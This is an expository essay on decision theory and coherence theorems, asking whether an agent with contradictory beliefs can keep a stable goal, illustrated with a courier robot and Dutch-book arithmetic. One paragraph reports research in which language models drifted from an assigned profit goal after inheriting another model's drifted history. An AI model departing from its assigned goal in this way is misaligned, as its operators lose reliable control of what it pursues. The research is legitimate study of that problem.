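# Can a system hold stable goals over an inconsistent world model?

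## The question and its terms

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should follow from what it believes and values. The agent may be a person, an animal, a company or a machine. On the standard account, expected utility theory, an agent rates each available action by averaging the value of its possible results, weighted by how likely each one is, and takes the action with the highest rating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the account is concerned with how an agent's beliefs and desires fit together. It does not require the beliefs to be true or the desires to be admirable.

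An average needs a single set of weights, however, and an agent with contradictory beliefs has more than one. People often contradict themselves, and so do large language models (AI systems that produce text), whose answers can conflict when the wording of a question changes. It still seems natural to say that a driver with muddled beliefs about the traffic wants to get home. Philosophers have asked for decades whether such descriptions of people are literally correct, what the wants refer to, and how much harm the muddle does. These are now practical questions about software too. The safety of an AI agent depends on its goals and beliefs together, as the mathematician Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety*, and nobody can assume that those beliefs are consistent.

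### Expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with credence 0.7 in rain is 70% confident that it will rain. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes according to how much the agent values each. The expected utility of an action *A* combines the two:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *U(o)* is the utility of an outcome, and *P_A(o)* is the agent's probability for that outcome on the supposition that it does *A*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) adds the condition that the probabilities must be additive. If two events exclude each other, the credence that one or the other happens must equal the sum of the credences in each. It follows that credences in a claim and in its negation add up to 1.

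The probabilities *P_A(o)* come from the agent's world model, which is whatever in the system predicts what will happen, including what would follow from each possible action. Levine writes a world model as two rules, one for which states of the world produce which observations and one for how each action changes the state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use the term more narrowly in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. They require an internal representation of the world's current state, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's encoding of its position on a floor plan, and leave the effects of actions for later work. By their definition, a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table has no world model. The broad sense includes the lookup table, and it is the sense that matters for choice, because the formula requires predictions about actions, however the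 system produces them.

### A courier and a bridge

Suppose a courier robot's only goal is to deliver as fast as possible. It can take the road, which always takes 20 minutes, or a bridge, which takes 10 minutes if it is open and 40 if it is closed and the robot has to turn back and go round. The robot has a credence of 0.7 that the bridge is open and, in a different part of its software, a credence of 0.5 that it is closed.

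If the route planner uses the first belief, it treats the chance of closure as 0.3, and the bridge route has an expected time of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19 minutes. This is one minute less than the road, so the robot takes the bridge. If the planner uses the second belief, the bridge route has an expected time of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 25 minutes, and the robot takes the road. The goal is the same in both cases (utility is minus the number of minutes), but the robot chooses a different route.

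Using both credences at once does not help, because the weights add up to 1.2 and the formula no longer gives an average. The bridge comes out at 0.7 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 27 minutes. The road comes out at 0.7 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 24 minutes, which cannot be right because the road takes 20 minutes whatever the state of the bridge.

However, the contradiction does not always affect what the robot does. The two routes tie when the chance that the bridge is open is two thirds, and one of the robot's beliefs puts the chance above that while the other puts it below. If its credences had been 0.9 for open and 0.2 for closed, they would still have contradicted each other, but the expected times would have been 13 and 16 minutes, and the robot would have crossed the bridge on either belief. The harm an inconsistency does depends on both its size and the decisions the agent faces.

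### Inaccurate, inconsistent, incoherent, erratic

Beliefs are inaccurate when they do not match the world, even if they are consistent with one another. Levine's example is a pizza drone whose map labels a highway as the delivery address. The drone has a friendly goal and a consistent map of the city, but it sets the pizza down in traffic. This error gives no reason to doubt that the drone has a goal, and even helps explain what it was trying to do.

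Inconsistent beliefs or predictions cannot all be true. If the courier's planner predicts a 10-minute crossing while its messaging software tells the customer to expect 40 minutes because the bridge is closed, at least one of them is wrong, and we can know this without checking the bridge. The forum essay *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* distinguishes inconsistency from inaccuracy by comparing people with language models. It argues that people's errors are usually consistent with each other, whereas a language model contains many partial models of the world that do not fit together into a single model.

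Incoherence is the corresponding fault in probabilities. Credences are incoherent when no single probability distribution could produce them. In *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, Pettigrew (2017) imagines an influenza expert, Amira, with credence 0.5 that the next pandemic will come in 2019 and credence 0.1 that it will not. Her credences add up to 0.6 and the courier's add up to 1.2, when each pair should add up to 1. Philosophers usually explain the problem with a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own credences but together lose money whatever happens.

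Coherence does not guarantee accuracy. A robot with credence 0.99 that a bridge is open and 0.01 that it is closed is coherent, even if the city demolished the bridge last year. Incoherence, however, does guarantee some inaccuracy. Exactly one of "open" and "closed" is true, so if the robot's credences in them sum to 1.2, at least one must be inaccurate.

Random variation is a separate case, and the easiest to confuse with the others. A second courier might form a fresh opinion each morning, with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 on some days and 0.5 and 0.5 on others. Like the first courier, it takes the bridge on some days and the road on others, but its credences on any given day are coherent. Pettigrew sets such cases aside by stipulating that an agent's credences are the ones it really has, as opposed to its reports of them or the results of an imperfect measurement. An experimenter cannot rely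 on that stipulation. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) compared language models' direct estimates of an event's probability with the estimates implied by their own answers about the cases into which the event divides. It put some of the questions in three wordings and subtracted the scatter between wordings, so that a noisy but coherent model would score about zero. Two models had the same average discrepancy before this correction, but GLM 5.3's was mostly scatter, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's largely persisted across wordings.

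Confusingly, some researchers also use "incoherence" for the scatter itself. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into bias, the part that stays the same between attempts, and variance, the part that changes:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Their *error incoherence* is variance divided by total error. At 0, the model makes the same mistakes every time, and at 1, its mistakes have no consistent direction. Suppose the bridge is the right choice one day, and score the bridge as 1 and the road as 0. A robot that always takes the road has an error of 1, all of it bias, so its error incoherence is 0. A robot that takes each route half the time has an error of 0.5, of which 0.25 is squared bias and 0.25 is variance, so its error incoherence is 0.5. Error incoherence does not measure whether the robot's credences sum to 1. A robot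 that holds credences of 0.7 and 0.5 every day, and always consults the second, is probabilistically incoherent even though its choices have no variance.

### What counts as a goal

The courier's goal was stipulated. For a system that somebody else built, or that training produced, "having a goal" can mean several things, and the same machine may have a given goal in one sense but not in another.

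The most permissive definition of a goal treats it as a pattern in behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called something an intentional system if an observer can usefully predict it by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) keeps this test but treats successful prediction as evidence that the system is an agent, much as the success of physics is evidence that gravity exists, rather than as what makes it an agent by definition. A more exact version, which Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine and criticise in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, counts a system as directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it optimises for that goal predicts its behaviour well. A mouse that keeps heading for the cheese would count as directed at it, unlike one that wanders at random.

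Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness is not an objective quantity, for two reasons. First, if a maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse's wandering is indistinguishable from pursuit. Second, behaviour leaves the content of the goal open. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and in many mazes it would behave the same way in all three cases. Their conclusion seems too strong in general, since further experiments can rule out some of the candidates, but the difficulty is real for anyone who has only a record of past behaviour.

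*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) allows that an agent can usefully count as having beliefs even if it does not exactly maximise any utility function. It points to random utility models, in which the agent maximises utility plus a random shock. Under such a model, an agent that wants the fastest delivery can still take an occasional wrong turn. The courier's flips, however, depend on which belief the planner consults. An observer who knew which belief it was consulting could predict every flip, so the flips are not random shocks.

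On a second view, a goal is a utility function. This is more precise than a ranking of outcomes, because the sizes of the numbers matter. Suppose a robot minimises the square of the delivery time, which penalises long delays disproportionately. It ranks 10, 20 and 40 minutes exactly as the courier does. But with credence 0.7 that the bridge is open, the expected squared time is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 1,600 = 550 for the bridge and 400 for the road, so the robot takes the road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* makes the same point with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

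The example also shows why goals are hard to infer from choices. Someone who sees the robot courier take the road cannot tell whether it has low confidence in the bridge or a strong aversion to delay. More generally, Levine notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of world model and goal. Decision theorists disagree about whether utility is a real quantity, such as strength of desire, or only a convenient way to represent preferences. The dispute matters more when beliefs are inconsistent. If utility is a real quantity, the courier can have a definite utility function even if its beliefs about the bridge are confused. But if utility only represents preferences, and those preferences reverse between contexts, there may be no single utility function that represents them.

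The third view locates goals inside the system, as representations of a target. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) defines a goal as a representation that controls rational behaviour and combines with other representations, including new knowledge. It cites a classic kind of experiment in which the experimenter trains a rat to find water in a maze, then moves the water. The rat was acting on a goal if it soon stops heading for the old place, and on habit if it keeps going there. The courier passes a test like this if it has a stored instruction to minimise delivery time and its planner applies that instruction to the courier's current beliefs about the roads. On this view, the courier can have one goal despite its two contradictory credences because the goal is stored separately from them, although real systems do not always separate goals from beliefs so clearly.

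### What counts as stable

A stable goal keeps the same target across some kind of change, most familiarly the passage of time. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told language models to maximise profit in a simulated stock market while messages pressed them to favour low-emission companies. They scored drift from 0, when all the money was in investments that served the assigned goal, to 1, when it was all in investments that served the rival goal. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at essentially zero for 30 steps. But when models took over a portfolio and message history in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued to drift. Some of these appeared to identify the correct goal but still failed to pursue it effectively, so they seem to have kept a representation of the goal that their behaviour did not follow.

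A goal can also be stable over time in one setting but differ in another. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, sometimes with no surrounding task and sometimes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models ranked 50 outcomes in broadly the same order across settings. However, the rates at which they traded one outcome against another, such as lives in one region against lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47, and these shifts varied systematically with the setting. This is strong evidence that the measured preferences depend on context, but weaker evidence that goals do, because a new setting might change what a model takes an outcome to involve without changing its values. The courier is an example of this, since its choice varies with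 context while its goal stays the same.

Finally, a goal may or may not survive the correction of a belief. If the courier learns that the bridge is certainly open, it should cross, because that takes 10 minutes instead of 20. If it learns that the bridge is certainly closed, it should take the road. Either correction helps it pursue the same goal, but only because "fastest delivery" means the same thing before and after. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes how a goal may no longer be well defined if it refers to things in the agent's model of the world and the agent replaces that model. For example, if a courier's instruction is to reach a certain cell of a grid map, and its engineers install a street map without cells, the instruction no longer refers to anything. A robot with two grid maps that put the customer's door in different cells has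 a version of this problem even before any correction.

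## What coherence theorems say about inconsistent beliefs

The courier robot has credence 0.7 that the bridge is open and credence 0.5 that it is closed. Decision theorists have proved several results that bear on agents like this, which people who write about AI often call "coherence theorems". These writers usually conclude that an agent whose beliefs and preferences do not fit together will needlessly give up things it values. The theorems settle little about whether such an agent can still have a stable goal, partly because the best-known argument from them assumes that the agent has a goal.

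### Three theorems

In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated credences as prices. In his approach, an agent with credence 0.7 that a bridge is open regards $0.70 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the bridge is open and nothing if it is closed, and must be willing to buy or sell any number of tickets at that price. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models for Degrees of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) presents de Finetti's theorem as a game. A Bookie announces a price for each ticket, and a Gambler then chooses how many of each to buy or sell. The Gambler can guarantee a profit if and only if no probability distribution could have produced the Bookie's prices.

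Requiring a single price for buying and selling is a strong demand on an agent with conflicting evidence. Schervish and colleagues also describe a more general result, in which the Bookie may post a lower price for buying and a higher one for selling. These prices are safe if they are the lowest and highest values within some set of probability distributions. The courier could then offer to buy "open" tickets at $0.50 and sell them at $0.70 without giving anyone a guaranteed profit.

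John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, writing in the 1940s, began with preferences instead of credences. Their agent chooses between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities, and its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
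- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a mixture of X with a third lottery Z to the same mixture of Y with Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the option with higher expected utility. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem does not assume known probabilities. His agent ranks acts, such as taking the bridge, whose results depend on facts it does not know. If its rankings satisfy his axioms, which also include completeness and transitivity, then there is a probability function and a utility function such that the agent ranks all acts by their expected utility.

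The courier violates Savage's axioms because its ranking of the two routes depends on which belief its planner consults. This does not show that its utilities are faulty. Savage's method derives beliefs and utilities from the same choices, so when the derivation fails, we cannot tell from the choices alone which of the two is at fault. We know that the fault lies in the courier's beliefs only because we stipulated its goal.

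### The Dutch book argument

De Finetti's theorem applies to the courier directly. Suppose a bookmaker sells it two tickets at its own prices:

| Ticket | Price | Pays if the bridge is open | Pays if the bridge is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Open" | $0.70 | $1 | $0 |
| "Closed" | $0.50 | $0 | $1 |
| Both | $1.20 | $1 | $1 |

The courier pays $1.20 and gets back $1, so it loses $0.20 whatever the state of the bridge. The bookmaker can make this profit without knowing what that state is. If the two credences had added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from the courier instead.

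The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the Dutch book argument to a passing remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and sets out the argument as follows. An agent's credences determine which bets it should regard as fair. If the credences violate the axioms of probability, some set of those bets would guarantee the agent a loss. The agent therefore ought to have credences that obey the axioms.

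The theorem proves only the second step, and the others can be disputed. The courier might never meet a bookmaker. If it did, it could add up the two prices, see that it was about to pay $1.20 for a guaranteed $1, and refuse. The argument also depends on the assumption that two bets that are fair separately are fair together, and an agent with the courier's credences might reasonably deny this.

*Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (Mahtani) avoids some of these worries by comparing a Dutch book to a test of logic. A set of sentences is inconsistent if no interpretation of their terms makes them all true. On Mahtani's account, an agent is incoherent if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. The loss is a symptom of a fault in the agent's beliefs, which exists whether or not anyone exploits it. This reading seems better,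 but it sets a very demanding standard, because an agent can be incoherent just by failing to notice that two complicated claims conflict. Logical induction, a later theory of reasoning with limited computing time, relaxes that standard.

### The accuracy argument

De Finetti himself had doubts about the betting test. An agent that expects a particular opponent might announce prices that differ from its real credences. He therefore proposed a second test, with no opponent, which penalises each credence by the square of its distance from the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false).

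If the bridge is open, the courier's penalty is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.34. If the bridge is closed, it is (0 − 0.7)² + (1 − 0.5)² = 0.74. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 do better in both cases:

| Credences in "open" and "closed" | Penalty if open | Penalty if closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

So the courier could be certain of becoming more accurate without learning anything about the bridge. *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2008) retells de Finetti's geometric explanation. On a graph with the credence in "open" on one axis and the credence in "closed" on the other, the coherent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0), certainty that the bridge is open, to (0, 1), certainty that it is closed. The courier's pair, (0.7, 0.5), lies off the line. The nearest point on the line is (0.6,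 0.4), which is closer to both ends. A pair already on the line cannot improve in this way, because moving closer to one end takes it further from the other. The same reasoning works for any finite number of claims, and de Finetti used it to prove that the betting test and the accuracy test rule out exactly the same credences.

The result also holds for scoring rules other than squared error. A rule is strictly proper if an agent expects the best score only by reporting the credence it actually has. Under any continuous, strictly proper rule, every finite set of incoherent credences has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever happens. Schervish and colleagues found that when the rule is discontinuous, there may be no such alternative, although under mild conditions the agent can still do better by choosing its forecast at random from several.

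### Degrees of incoherence

Both tests sort credences into coherent and incoherent, and by that standard nearly every real agent fails. A more useful question is how badly it fails. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence as the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked, and with this measure they found that language models' forecasts are often incoherent. For credences *p* in a list of claims, the measure is

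$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_{i} b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

Here *b_i* is the bettor's stake on claim *i*, which is negative for a bet against it, and *M_ij* is 1 if claim *i* is true in state *j* and 0 otherwise. The sum is the bettor's profit in state *j*. The minimum takes the bettor's worst state, and the maximum takes the best set of bets whose stakes total no more than 1. The bettor sells the courier half a ticket of each kind, collecting 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60 and paying out 0.50, for a guaranteed profit of 0.10.

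The same number measures a distance. Andrews and Sarkar prove that

$$\ell(p) = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{i}\ \left|(M\pi)_i - p_i\right|$$

where *π* is any probability distribution over the states and *(Mπ)_i* is the probability it gives to claim *i*. In words, the guaranteed profit equals the distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones, if we measure distance by the largest change to any single credence.

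The proof has three steps. First, a bettor's profit in the worst state equals its lowest expected profit under any distribution over states, because an average is never lower than the lowest number in it. Second, expected profit is linear in the stakes and in the distribution, so by the minimax theorem the best guaranteed profit is the same whether the stakes or the distribution is chosen first. Third, a bettor who already knows the distribution does best by putting the whole stake on the claim where the agent's credence is furthest from the probability under that distribution, and its expected profit is that gap. The best guaranteed profit is therefore the size of the largest gap under the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible. For the courier, this distribution gives 0.6 to "open" and 0.4 to "closed". Each credence is off by 0.1, and any other distribution is further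 from at least one of them.

The measure depends on which claims we ask about, and adding a claim can raise it but never lower it. The courier would score zero if we asked only whether the bridge is open.

The score also depends on what we divide the sure loss by. In *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane divided it by the amount that one side or the other puts at risk. The courier puts up $1.20 and the bookmaker puts up the remaining $0.80 of the two payouts, so the courier loses a sixth of its outlay and the bookmaker makes a 25% profit. The choice of divisor can also change which bets are best. In an example from Schervish and colleagues' 1999 paper, a Bookie offers prices of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 on three events of which exactly one will happen. Using all three, the Gambler gains 0.5 on an outlay of 1.5, which is a third. Using only the first two, the Gambler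 gains at least 0.3 on an outlay of 0.7, which is three sevenths.

### Why being closer to coherence helps

De Bona and Staffel argue in *Updating Incoherent Credences* (2021) that each step towards coherence brings a benefit, even if no real agent is ever fully coherent. They cap each stake at 1 instead of capping the total, so the maximum sure loss equals the sum of the changes needed to reach coherence. For the courier, this is 0.20. Moving halfway to the nearest coherent credences, to 0.65 and 0.45, would reduce its maximum sure loss to 0.10. Its accuracy penalty would also fall, to 0.325 if the bridge is open and 0.725 if it is closed. Their *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017) shows that some ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy, for suitable measures of incoherence and accuracy.

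Their later paper also addresses how an incoherent agent should learn. Under the standard rule, conditionalization, an agent that learns *B* adopts its old credence in each claim given *B*, but this presupposes coherent credences. Suppose Jane and Clara both have credence 0.4 in "*A* and *B*", 0.4 in "*B* but not *A*", and 0.9 in *B*. The first two should add up to the third, so a bookmaker can already take a sure $0.10 from either of them. If they learn *B*, Jane plans to have credence 0.5 in *A*, while Clara plans to have 0.3. Only Clara's plan increases the possible sure loss, because a bookmaker can exploit the gap between her present and planned credences. Some ways of updating incoherent credences are therefore better than others, and an agent can update sensibly without first removing the contradiction.

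Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, accepts that incoherence is a defect but denies that the size of the sure loss measures how well credences guide action. In his example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads but has credence 0.2 in both heads and tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. He must choose between option F, which is worth 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and option G, which is worth −1 and 6. With his credence of 0.2 in heads he chooses G, which has an expected value of 4.6 by the coin's real chances. Moving to 0.5 would make him immune to Dutch books, but he would then choose F, which has an expected value of only 3.8 by those same chances.

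The same thing can happen to the courier. Suppose the bridge is really open on 70% of mornings. On mornings when the planner consults its first belief, the courier takes the bridge and averages 19 minutes. If an engineer corrects the planner's credences to 0.6 and 0.4, the planner expects the bridge to take 22 minutes, so it always sends the courier by the 20-minute road. Konek keeps De Bona and Staffel's strategy but replaces sure loss with a scoring rule that measures how well credences guide choices. He shows that if this rule is similar enough to the one that measures accuracy, some way of approaching coherence is guaranteed to improve both scores. Which way is best still depends on the evidence, as Joshua's case shows.

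### What a sure loss presupposes

So far the courier has been losing dollars, but its only goal is fast delivery. We can construct the same Dutch book using minutes instead. A dispatcher offers the courier two deals. In the first, it waits 7 minutes before setting out, and the dispatcher takes 10 minutes off its journey if the bridge is open. In the second, it waits another 5 minutes, and the dispatcher takes 10 minutes off if the bridge is closed. Both deals are fair by the courier's credences. If it accepts both, it waits 12 minutes to save 10, and the parcel arrives 2 minutes later than it would have without the deals.

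This is a loss by the courier's own standard because it wants a fast delivery throughout, from the first deal until the parcel arrives. If it had come to prefer slow deliveries halfway through, the extra 2 minutes would be a gain. The Dutch book argument therefore works only if the agent's goal is stable, at least while the bets last. It can show that an agent's beliefs serve its goal badly, but not that agents with incoherent beliefs lack stable goals, because an agent with no goal could not lose anything. The accuracy argument does not show that they lack stable goals either, since it is not about goals.

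Money pumps may seem a bigger problem for the idea of a goal, because they exploit preferences. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* cites an example from AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A traveller who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland spends a lot of money on taxis going round in circles. The traveller has no ranking of the cities, and therefore no utility function over them.

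However, contradictory beliefs can produce the same pattern in an agent whose goal never changes. Suppose the courier plans to take the road, and the dispatcher delays it by half a minute each time it changes route. When the planner uses the first belief, the bridge looks a minute faster, so the courier accepts the delay and switches. When the planner uses the second, the road looks 5 minutes faster, so the courier accepts another delay and switches back, ending up on its original route a minute behind. An observer would see something much like Omohundro's traveller, but the courier has wanted the fastest delivery throughout. An observer can therefore infer from a money pump that something in the agent conflicts, but not whether it is the agent's preferences or its beliefs.

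### Must a competent agent maximise expected utility?

Many writers on AI risk draw a stronger conclusion from these theorems. Arbital suggests that an agent whose behaviour does not fit any consistent overall ranking must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some available alternative is never worse and sometimes better. If so, and if advanced AI systems avoid dominated strategies, they will behave as if they maximised expected utility. On this view, an inconsistent world model would become consistent as the system became more competent.

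In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any such theorem exists and reviews the results that people usually cite. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage establish which preferences a utility function can represent, and do not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems do concern sure losses, but they constrain only credences, and an agent with perfect credences can still have disorderly preferences. The complete class theorem, which comes closest, states that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. However, it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

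Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose you cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, you would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If you still cannot choose once the dollar is added, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

A money pump seems to exploit such gaps. You hold the egg and swap it for the album, since you do not prefer the egg. Then you swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since you do not prefer the album. You end up with something worse than you started with. But your preferences did not force you to make either swap, and Thornley suggests preventing the loss by never choosing an option that you consider strictly worse than one you have already turned down. Having turned down the egg, you would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album.

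Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to choose against its preferences, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and now must choose between B and C. It prefers B to C, but the policy rules out B because B is worse than A. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Since both remaining options are worse than A, an agent that foresaw this choice would have taken A.

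Preferential gaps are a natural way to handle conflicting beliefs. Suppose the courier ranked one plan above another only when that plan was better under both of its beliefs. It would then have no preference between the bridge and the road. It might still accept a half-minute delay to switch from the road to the bridge, but it would refuse another half-minute delay to switch back, because the road with a minute's delay is worse than the road it turned down, whichever belief is right. The dispatcher could therefore no longer exploit the contradiction in the courier's beliefs, even though it would remain.

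The forum essay *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the general claim precisely for games with many turns and finds a counterexample, even where the agent ranks all the outcomes. In effect, someone secretly writes down a whole number, and the player can either walk away or name a number. A player who names a number loses if it matches the secret one and wins otherwise. Walking away is not dominated, because any number the player names could be the secret one. But walking away does not maximise expected utility, because whatever probabilities the player assigns to the infinitely many numbers, some number will be so unlikely that naming it is a good bet, no matter how bad losing would be.

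According to the essay, the complete class theorem does give the desired result for games with one turn. This must require a limited set of options, since a player could name a whole number in a single turn. In the discussion of the essay, one reader objects that dominance is too lenient a standard, because a player who refuses every bet it could lose will miss many good ones. That is a fair criticism of the player, but it relies on a notion of good odds, and the theorem was supposed to show why an agent needs one.

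*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth, 2024) replies to the sceptics with a theorem that involves no trades or adversaries. An agent moves through a series of states, always knowing where it is and where each action leads, and only the final state has any value. Suppose a robot can drive from any depot to any other at each step, but always stays where it is. If this policy is optimal, depot A must be at least as good as depot B, because a robot that starts at A could have ended at B. By the same reasoning, B must be at least as good as A, and likewise for every other pair, so the policy is optimal only if all the depots are equally good.

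More generally, if a policy sometimes picks X over Y and sometimes Y over X when it could have reached either, it can be optimal only if X and Y have equal value. If these equalities connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only for trivial goals, which value every final state equally. Otherwise, some ranking of the groups of equal states gives a nontrivial goal for which the policy is optimal.

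Wentworth's theorem does show that avoiding waste matters even when there is no bookmaker to exploit the agent. It answers Thornley less well, because it treats an agent that chooses both ways as indifferent, whereas Thornley would say that the agent may have a preferential gap. Wentworth replies that coherence is about revealed preferences, the ones an agent's choices display, and that an agent has these whatever else it has. The theorem has a more serious limitation for agents with inconsistent beliefs, because it assumes that the agent knows everything relevant. Such an agent's changes of mind can only reflect its values, while the courier's reflect its beliefs. Wentworth acknowledges that uncertainty about the current state "completely destroys the proof".

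### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI researcher Rohin Shah raises a different problem in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, where he points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. We can construct one by assigning 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to anything else, where a situation includes the entire history up to that point. A robot that lies on the floor twitching perfectly maximises the function that rewards those twitches. The courier likewise maximises a function that assigns 1 to taking the bridge on the mornings when it takes the bridge and 1 to taking the road on the others. Every inconsistent agent therefore has a utility function in this sense, and having one is no evidence of whether the agent has a goal in the ordinary sense.

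Wentworth agrees with the mathematical point that any policy is optimal for some rewards if every step can carry its own reward. He therefore assigns value only to the final state in his theorem. Saying that an agent maximises utility tells us something about its behaviour only if we specify what the utility depends on.

Suppose the courier cares only about delivery time. Its switching between routes still fits a single coherent belief, because at a credence of exactly two thirds the routes tie and it may take either. But it also gives the dispatcher half a minute to switch to the bridge and another half a minute to switch back, and no single credence could make both worthwhile. The inconsistency therefore shows up as wasted time if we hold the goal fixed, but it may not show up at all if we leave the goal open.

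Another response defines goal-directedness by how a system is best predicted. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (Fernandez) proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as an expected-utility maximiser. The twitching robot is not goal-directed by this definition, because a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly is shorter than one that models the world and searches for the twitch that maximises utility. In reply, Shah objected to a looser version, in which a system is goal-directed for you if you predict it best by treating it as goal-directed. Many people's best model of their laptop is that it wants something, and this does not make laptops dangerous.

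Fernandez's idea suits the courier if we drop the assumption that it has a single set of beliefs. The best description of the courier is a program with one goal, two beliefs and a rule for which belief the planner uses. That program would be short and accurate, whereas a list of the courier's trips would be long and would not predict the next one.

### Pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts Shah's observation but thinks it proves less than it seems to. Coherence can make some behaviours more likely than others even if it rules none out. An agent is not coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour; coherence depends on what the agent actually believes and prefers.

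Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to $7 for access to morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it wants a good membership and wants to save money, and weighs the two inconsistently from one comparison to the next, its own preferences give it a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and more coherent competitors may displace it.

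Grace expects an agent that reforms itself in this way to resemble its earlier self, with less internal conflict. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to acquire an unrelated goal. She also expects the agent to become more effective, because it will no longer undo its own work.

The effect on a goal's stability depends on whether the conflict is in the system's preferences or its beliefs. The gym assistant's conflict is in its preferences, so resolving it means changing the program's goal at least slightly. The courier's conflict is in its beliefs, and its goal gives it a reason to reconcile its two credences, because the contradiction makes it lose minutes. Reconciling them would leave the goal unchanged.

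It is unclear how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Grace points out that an agent needs some way to notice its inconsistency, care about it and correct it, and she leaves open whether a truly incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform. People have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, yet they still give inconsistent answers to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which a common pattern of answers violates the independence axiom.

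## How an agent can act on contradictory beliefs

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement whatsoever. Logicians call this principle explosion. Suppose that the courier, instead of having credences, simply believes both that the bridge is open and that it is not. It can then reason as follows:

1. The bridge is open. (This is one of its beliefs.)
2. Either the bridge is open or driving into the river is the fastest route. (This follows from 1, because an "either/or" statement is true if at least one half is true.)
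3. The bridge is not open. (This is its other belief.)
4. Driving into the river is the fastest route. (This follows from 2 and 3, because ruling out one half leaves the other.)

The same argument works with "staying in the garage" in place of "driving into the river". An agent that acted on every consequence of its beliefs could therefore justify any action, and its goal would not affect what it did.

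The same problem arises with credences. If the planner's premises include its credences of 0.7 and 0.5 and the rule that they must add up to 1, it can derive 1.2 = 1. Subtracting 1 from each side gives 0.2 = 0, and multiplying by 5 gives 1 = 0. Every number then equals zero, including the expected time of every route.

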